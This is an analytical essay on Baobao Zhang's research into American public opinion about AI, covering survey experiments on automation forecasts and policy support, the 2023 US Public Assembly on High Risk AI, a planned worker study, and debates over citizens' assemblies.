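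How much disbelief in the forecast matters depends on the question. A government can learn from the results whether publicizing an early forecast will build support for retraining, because people in real life will also judge whether the forecast is credible. But the abstract also relates the results to research on whether *feeling* closer to a risk increases support for policies against it, and disbelief is a serious problem for answering that question.

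A placebo test comparing how much each group trusted the experts would have helped. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test the role of the forecasts' credibility. Attributing every date to the same named panel might reduce differences in credibility, though even a respected panel can make an unbelievable prediction. An embedded natural experiment could describe a world in which a fire at a chip factory either delays transformative AI by decades or narrowly fails to. The date would then depend partly on luck, but respondents would be judging a fictional world, not their own job prospects.

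The credibility explanation also has a weakness, because many Americans already expected human-level AI very soon. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that the median respondent in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, thought it was five years away. A forecast of 2026 or 2030 would not have seemed absurd to people who held that view. Perhaps the early dates had little effect because they matched what people already believed. But that can't explain why the 2060 forecast raised worry, since it should have reassured them.

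### Other explanations for the null results

Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Respondents who read about the rapid development of AI predicted automation only slightly sooner, which makes the lack of change in their policy views less informative. For example, if one in ten respondents had accepted the 2026 forecast, and support for a basic income had risen by 20 percentage points among them, average support in the group would have risen by only two points.

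The study was too small to detect a change like that. If the 2,440 respondents divided evenly, each group had about 610 people. For a policy with 50% support, the standard error of the difference between two groups, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.25 ÷ 610 + 0.25 ÷ 610) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points, to give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing all three forecast groups together with the control group lowers this to about 6.5 points. Menon and Zhang would probably have detected a large rise in support for a basic income, but they could easily have missed a rise of three or four points.

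A short text may also be too weak to change anyone's politics. Yet survey experiments can have larger effects than real news, since respondents read material they might otherwise miss. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared experiments on Medicare and immigration with government announcements on the same subjects. The experiments changed people's knowledge and attitudes, while the announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. If a forecast doesn't change people's politics even when they are paying attention to it, one more headline is unlikely to, though months of coverage or seeing a colleague lose a job to AI might.

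More personal information seems more likely to change people's policy preferences. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers the probability of job loss in particular occupations, which changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. A nurse may take a figure for nurses more seriously than a warning about "a wide range of professions".

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information reduced their concerns overall, but it shifted what they wanted from government in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand.

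Worry about technology may not drive demand for these policies. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* reports that people who worried about technology wanted to slow it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for those who lose out. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Those who used it liked the technology more and felt no more at risk, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policies.

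Of Zhang's two studies, "No Rage Against the Machines" is the better evidence that fear of automation doesn't automatically lead people to demand help, because the information given to participants changed their beliefs about the threat. "Future Shock or Future Shrug?" mainly shows that announcing an early date for automation is a poor way to build support. It can't show how people would react if they actually believed their jobs would last only two more years.

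### Has opinion moved since 2024?

More than half of American workers told the Pew Research Center that they were worried about how employers might use AI in the future, and 36% said they were hopeful, according to AEI's *New Poll on Workers' Attitudes to AI Reinforces Old Divides* (2025). Pew's question wasn't specifically about job loss, so its results can't be compared directly with Menon and Zhang's.

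The public also supports several of the policies that the forecasts did not make more popular. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found public support for retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income, while experts strongly favored targeted measures such as retraining. If public support was already high in 2024, a forecast had less room to raise it.

Political arguments may sway people even when forecasts do not. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. Many respondents were pessimistic about jobs. Political narratives about AI changed respondents' policy preferences but also made them less likely to mobilize.

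None of this shows that worry about jobs has risen since March 2024. The Sentience Institute found that concern about AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but that was before Menon and Zhang's experiment. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* points to a lack of surveys that track opinion over time, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey can't follow changes in individuals' views. The people they surveyed had seen chatbots but not today's AI agents, so a forecast of imminent job losses might seem more believable now. Repeating the experiment would test that, though it would need new dates because 2026 is almost over.

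## The public assembly, the worker study and the case for public participation

People in Zhang's survey experiments read a short text and answered questions immediately, and such quick opinions can be shallow. In a 2020 talk, *How social science research can inform AI governance*, Zhang reported that Americans in the 2018 survey had considered all 13 governance challenges important. An audience member asked whether the list had included a made-up challenge, to check whether people would call anything important. It had not, but Zhang said the next round could include one.

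In October 2023 Zhang held the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, an exercise in deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss an issue in depth instead of only voting on it. Forty US residents spent about 40 hours learning about AI, hearing from experts and debating before they recommended policies.

Zhang commissioned the assembly from the Center for New Democratic Processes (CNDP), a nonpartisan nonprofit in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Center for New Democratic Processes* dates the group to 1974 and calls it the Jefferson Center as well. CNDP's main method is the Citizens Jury, in which a small group hears evidence on a public question and makes recommendations. CNDP lists juries on AI and on pandemic data sharing among its other projects.

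### How the assembly worked

In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, conducted before the event, Zhang said the team would send a recruitment survey to a large random sample of American adults, ask for volunteers, and use an algorithm to choose among them. The 40 participants came from about 2,000 survey respondents, according to Syracuse University's *Who Gets to Govern AI?*, an undated profile probably from 2025.

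The algorithm balanced giving volunteers an equal chance of selection against making the group resemble the country. Suppose 300 people volunteer and 200 of them are women. A plain lottery gives everyone a 13% chance, but about 27 of the 40 seats go to women. Reserving 20 seats for each sex fixes the mix, but then each man has a 20% chance and each woman only 10%. Balancing race and region as well can make the chances very unequal.

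The participants came from 21 states, ranged from college students to retirees and covered the political spectrum. Schmidt Sciences describes plans to offer them a stipend, high-speed internet, loaner laptops and help with childcare. Without this support, the assembly would have favored people with free time and a good computer.

Eight expert witnesses, whom Zhang describes as computer scientists and AI ethicists, taught the group. The plan was for each to write a short memo, give a presentation and take questions. They covered how AI works, the state of regulation, and four kinds of system:

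- search systems, which use people's browsing and search histories
- health systems, which use medical records
- face recognition, which uses images of faces
- administrative systems, which use records such as those a government agency keeps

According to Brookings, the participants discussed how to assess the risk of these uses, who should be accountable for them and what counts as harm. Zhang planned to survey the participants before and after the assembly to see whether they had learned anything, but they did not have to pass a test before voting on recommendations.

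### What the participants concluded

The participants thought AI could help doctors diagnose patients, but worried about wrong diagnoses and discrimination against marginalized groups. They thought face recognition could help with public safety and identity checks, but worried about privacy and about racial and gender bias.

Participants had clearer views on responsibility, Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*. They held users responsible for misusing AI, but a larger share wanted to hold developers and the organizations that deploy a system accountable when it causes harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was at fault. They also agreed that violating human or civil rights is a serious harm even when the system is "technically correct". For example, a face recognition system could correctly identify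 everyone at a peaceful protest and still violate their rights.

Zhang's essay gives no vote counts. "The majority" could mean 21 people or 35, which matters a good deal in a group of 40.

The later Syracuse University profile also reports the finding that general AI systems, including generative AI, pose a greater risk than systems built for one task. A general system can do so many things that its harms are hard to predict. In the same profile, Zhang mentions people's concern about young people harming themselves after relying on chatbots as therapists. Most of the widely reported cases came after October 2023, so she was probably describing general public concern rather than what the participants said.

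The team presented its report and a national survey at Brookings on December 13, 2023. That month, according to the Maxwell School, Zhang and three colleagues also briefed staff of the Congressional AI Caucus and gave a seminar at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

### What forty people can show

Forty people are too few for precise national percentages. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be:

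1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points

A vote of 24 to 16, or 60%, would be consistent with support from about 45% to 75% among Americans. The participants were also not a simple random sample, since people willing to spend 40 hours discussing AI policy probably differ from those who aren't. Balancing the group by race, gender and region can't fully correct for that.

An assembly is really meant to show what Americans *would* think if they had time to learn, and for that purpose 40 people count for even less. The formula assumes that they answer independently, but participants heard the same experts and spent eight days trying to persuade one another. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the size of the group, and ρ measures how much more alike its members' answers are than those of people from different groups. If ρ is only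 0.1:

40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 8

The assembly would then provide about as much evidence as eight people from eight separate assemblies. Estimating the real ρ would take several assemblies, preferably with different experts.

The choice of expert witnesses could easily have affected participants' views. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) lists groupthink, small samples and a framework set in advance among the weaknesses of citizens' juries, and calls for independent facilitation. Hiring CNDP helped with facilitation, but someone still had to choose the witnesses and topics. For instance, bias in face recognition is a standard subject in AI ethics, so participants may have already been worried about it or learned about it from the witnesses.

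The finding about general AI raises the same doubt. In March 2023, seven months before the assembly, Zhang said that the risks of generative AI were harder to know because it was relatively general-purpose. This doesn't mean that the organizers steered the group, because the argument is sensible and common. But a second assembly with witnesses who disagreed would be a better test.

The evidence on learning is also limited. Nearly all participants said at the end that they could tell someone what AI is and what it does, but this measures confidence more than knowledge. Zhang's essay doesn't report before-and-after scores. Even a clear improvement could come partly from news coverage or from taking the same survey twice. Separating these effects from the effect of deliberation requires a control group that answers the same questions without deliberating. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy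 Lab used control groups in a later project on a Colorado AI law, comparing 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67.

The assembly is better evidence that ordinary people with different politics can learn about AI and discuss it respectfully, since one example is enough to show that this is possible. In the 2020 talk, Zhang had predicted that partisanship would "creep into" AI governance, noting that Democrats distrusted facial recognition more than Republicans did. Yet she found that the participants' concerns crossed party lines, although people who volunteer for a long political discussion probably find it easier to agree than most people do.

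### Was it the first?

Zhang calls the event the first national public assembly on AI governance in the United States. Brookings more broadly calls it the country's "first national deliberative event on AI." The broader claim is harder to defend because the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, ran an exercise with OpenAI four months earlier.

That exercise involved 1,000 demographically representative Americans over two weeks in June 2023, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. Participants gave their priorities for keeping the public safe from AI's risks by comparing pairs of statements, and they could also add their own, according to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The 2018 survey let respondents rate more than one issue as very important, but participants in this exercise had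 to choose, for example, between preventing misinformation and avoiding too many rules.

Participants ranked highest a statement about avoiding overreliance on AI systems that people, including researchers, don't fully understand. Misuse was the top risk category, but participants cared more about good governance than about any single risk. Concerns about overbearing regulation ranked lowest.

The project was part of a program called Alignment Assemblies, but its participants ranked statements online, which is not deliberation in Zhang's sense. Only six of them joined a follow-up discussion with OpenAI. Zhang's claim therefore holds if an assembly means a group that learns and debates together. Whether the Brookings version holds depends on what counts as "deliberative".

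Participants in both exercises wanted oversight from outside the companies, and most Americans in the 2018 survey had already said that AI needs careful management. The longer, 40-hour format added detail on questions such as who should decide where the fault lies and whether an accurate system can still do serious harm.

The EPFL AI Center in Switzerland has since combined the two methods. In November 2025 it brought together 40 citizens for four days and paired their proposals with a survey of 734 residents of the country's French-speaking region.

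### The worker study

Zhang is using a similar combination to study generative AI at work, funded by her five-year CAREER grant from the US National Science Foundation. She plans to survey 1,500 workers, then hold in-depth interviews and workshops with 40. The topics include automation, job loss, shrinking opportunities and workplace surveillance, as well as benefits such as higher productivity. Youngman reports that the project also covers job satisfaction and skills. In a separate survey and workshops, Zhang will ask high school and college students how AI affects their plans for education and careers.

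Zhang hypothesizes that people's feelings about AI at work depend on how much power they have there. She expects workers with autonomy and leadership roles to feel less threatened than people who are starting out or have insecure jobs. The hypothesis takes up an idea from her article with Gingrich and Wu.

In the survey in *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This seems at first to contradict the hypothesis, because white-collar workers usually have more autonomy and, on Zhang's account, might be expected to worry less.

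But AI can also do more of white-collar workers' work. If this greater exposure raised their worry by 20 percentage points and their greater power lowered it by 9, the survey would show the 11-point gap it found, and Zhang would still be right about power. Many white-collar workers are also junior employees with little say at work.

A fair test has to compare workers with similar exposure but different amounts of power. For example, two customer service agents might do identical work, but only one has a union contract that requires the employer to consult staff about new software. A survey of 1,500 workers is large enough to detect fairly big differences. If half had high power and half had low power, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 5 points.

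The survey alone couldn't prove that power reduces fear, since workers may win promotions because they already like new technology. The interviews could help, because workers can describe how their jobs and views changed.

The Maxwell School's 2026 faculty page lists the grant, but Zhang's selected publications there include no results from it. The page also lists a related CIFAR project, "Generative AI at Work: Automation Anxiety Across Occupations".

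### What Zhang has argued in public

In *Public Engagement*, a list of her talks and writing for general readers, Zhang dates her *New York Times* essay "It's 2043. We Need a New American Dream for the A.I. Revolution" to August 12, 2019. The essay was part of a series of opinion pieces written from imagined futures. The first piece, Chiang's *It's 2059, and the Rich Kids Are Still Winning* (2019), has an editors' note calling it a work of fiction. According to Common Dreams' *It's 2025. The AI Revolution Is Destroying the American Dream* (2025), people in Zhang's imagined 2043 march in the streets to demand that the government guarantee their livelihoods when AI takes their jobs.

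That same year Zhang released "No Rage Against the Machines", with experiments in which learning about automation did not make people want more help. These results don't necessarily conflict with the essay, because its marchers live through an AI revolution, while the participants only read about one. But the essay is a scenario meant to provoke debate, and her own data gave little reason to expect such protests soon.

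In the 2020 talk, Zhang warned against "dangerous rhetoric" from people who promote an AI arms race and treat competition as all that matters. She feared that researchers in the United States, China or the European Union would care only about winning and ignore the risks of unsafe systems. She said GovAI's staff tried to write in ways that would not raise tensions between countries. She also encouraged researchers in Europe to work with colleagues in China.

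When someone asked which skills AI safety lacked, Zhang answered, "I'm not an AI safety expert", but she thought social scientists could help safety researchers run experiments on people. Because of her research, her statements carry more authority on what people think about AI and how to measure it than on how dangerous a particular system is.

She didn't want the public to become too afraid of AI either. She argued that people often reject nuclear energy because they associate it with nuclear weapons, and she hoped they would not reject useful AI in the same way.

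By 2023 Zhang was calling for firmer controls. In March the Future of Life Institute proposed in an open letter a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In Syracuse University's *AI Ethicist Addresses Safety and Oversight Concerns* (2023), Zhang agreed that developers needed to slow down, but thought a six-month pause would not help much by itself. Enforcing one would require at least a way to monitor developers' computing power or protection for whistleblowers. She did not trust companies to oversee themselves, because commercial pressure leaves their ethics teams with little power to stop a product. She considered the European Union's AI Act, which regulates riskier uses more strictly, a step in the right direction, but saw a difficulty with general-purpose AI, because the same system can write a joke for a friend or political news.

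On February 5, 2024, after the assembly, Zhang urged US agencies to explore using assemblies when they make AI policy and rules. She also wanted the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities to fund assemblies and independent evaluations of them, to keep both free of corporate interests. Her own assembly had relied on a fellowship from the philanthropy of a former Google chief executive.

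The Syracuse University profile describes Zhang's more recent worry about AI agents, which carry out broad instructions with little human input. She thinks weaker human control could lead to "disastrous consequences" and wants people to monitor AI, for instance as professional AI auditors. The public seems to share some of this caution. Participants in a deliberative forum described by Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI) favored agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses with safeguards such as privacy protection or user control.

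### Objections to assemblies

Cost is a problem, and Zhang accepts that participants, witnesses and facilitators need to be paid. She proposes meeting online, which saves money and lets people who can't travel take part. If the whole $200,000 fellowship had gone to the assembly and there had been no other funding, the assembly would have cost $5,000 per participant. That is expensive compared with a survey but a small expense for a federal agency writing a major rule.

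Some critics may also doubt that ordinary people know enough to make AI policy. Zhang relies on the expert witnesses to teach the participants, whose competence depends on the question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which doesn't require diagnosing an urgent technical failure. Deciding what counts as a serious harm is well suited to an assembly for the same reason. Whether general AI is more dangerous than specialized AI is partly a technical question, so the participants' opinion on it deserves less weight.

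Scale is a harder problem, because only forty people took part in the assembly and everyone else can at most read about it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, hopes that AI can ease the practical limits on deliberation, but argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern its use. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also supports using AI for this purpose, but concedes that parts of the approach have worked only in carefully designed settings.

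When an interviewer asked Zhang in 2023 why AI couldn't simply decide what a community's norms should be, she replied that people have conflicting views of what is best for society and need to work through them by talking to one another. That is a good reason not to replace the participants with AI, but it doesn't rule out software that translates, summarizes or helps run many small discussions at once.

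The most serious objection is that nobody has to act on what the public says. The plan was to send the assembly's report to policymakers and researchers and launch it in Washington, but Zhang's 2024 essay names no law or rule that changed as a result. Companies may sometimes have their own reasons to pay attention. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that involving the public in important decisions can cost a company less than rushing to comply with regulation or losing public trust.

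An agency could also promise to answer an assembly's recommendations without giving up its authority to decide. OpenAI made a similar promise in June 2023, when it agreed to consider and respond to the Collective Intelligence Project's report. In the essay, Zhang asks agencies to let assemblies inform their rules but doesn't ask them to commit to a reply.
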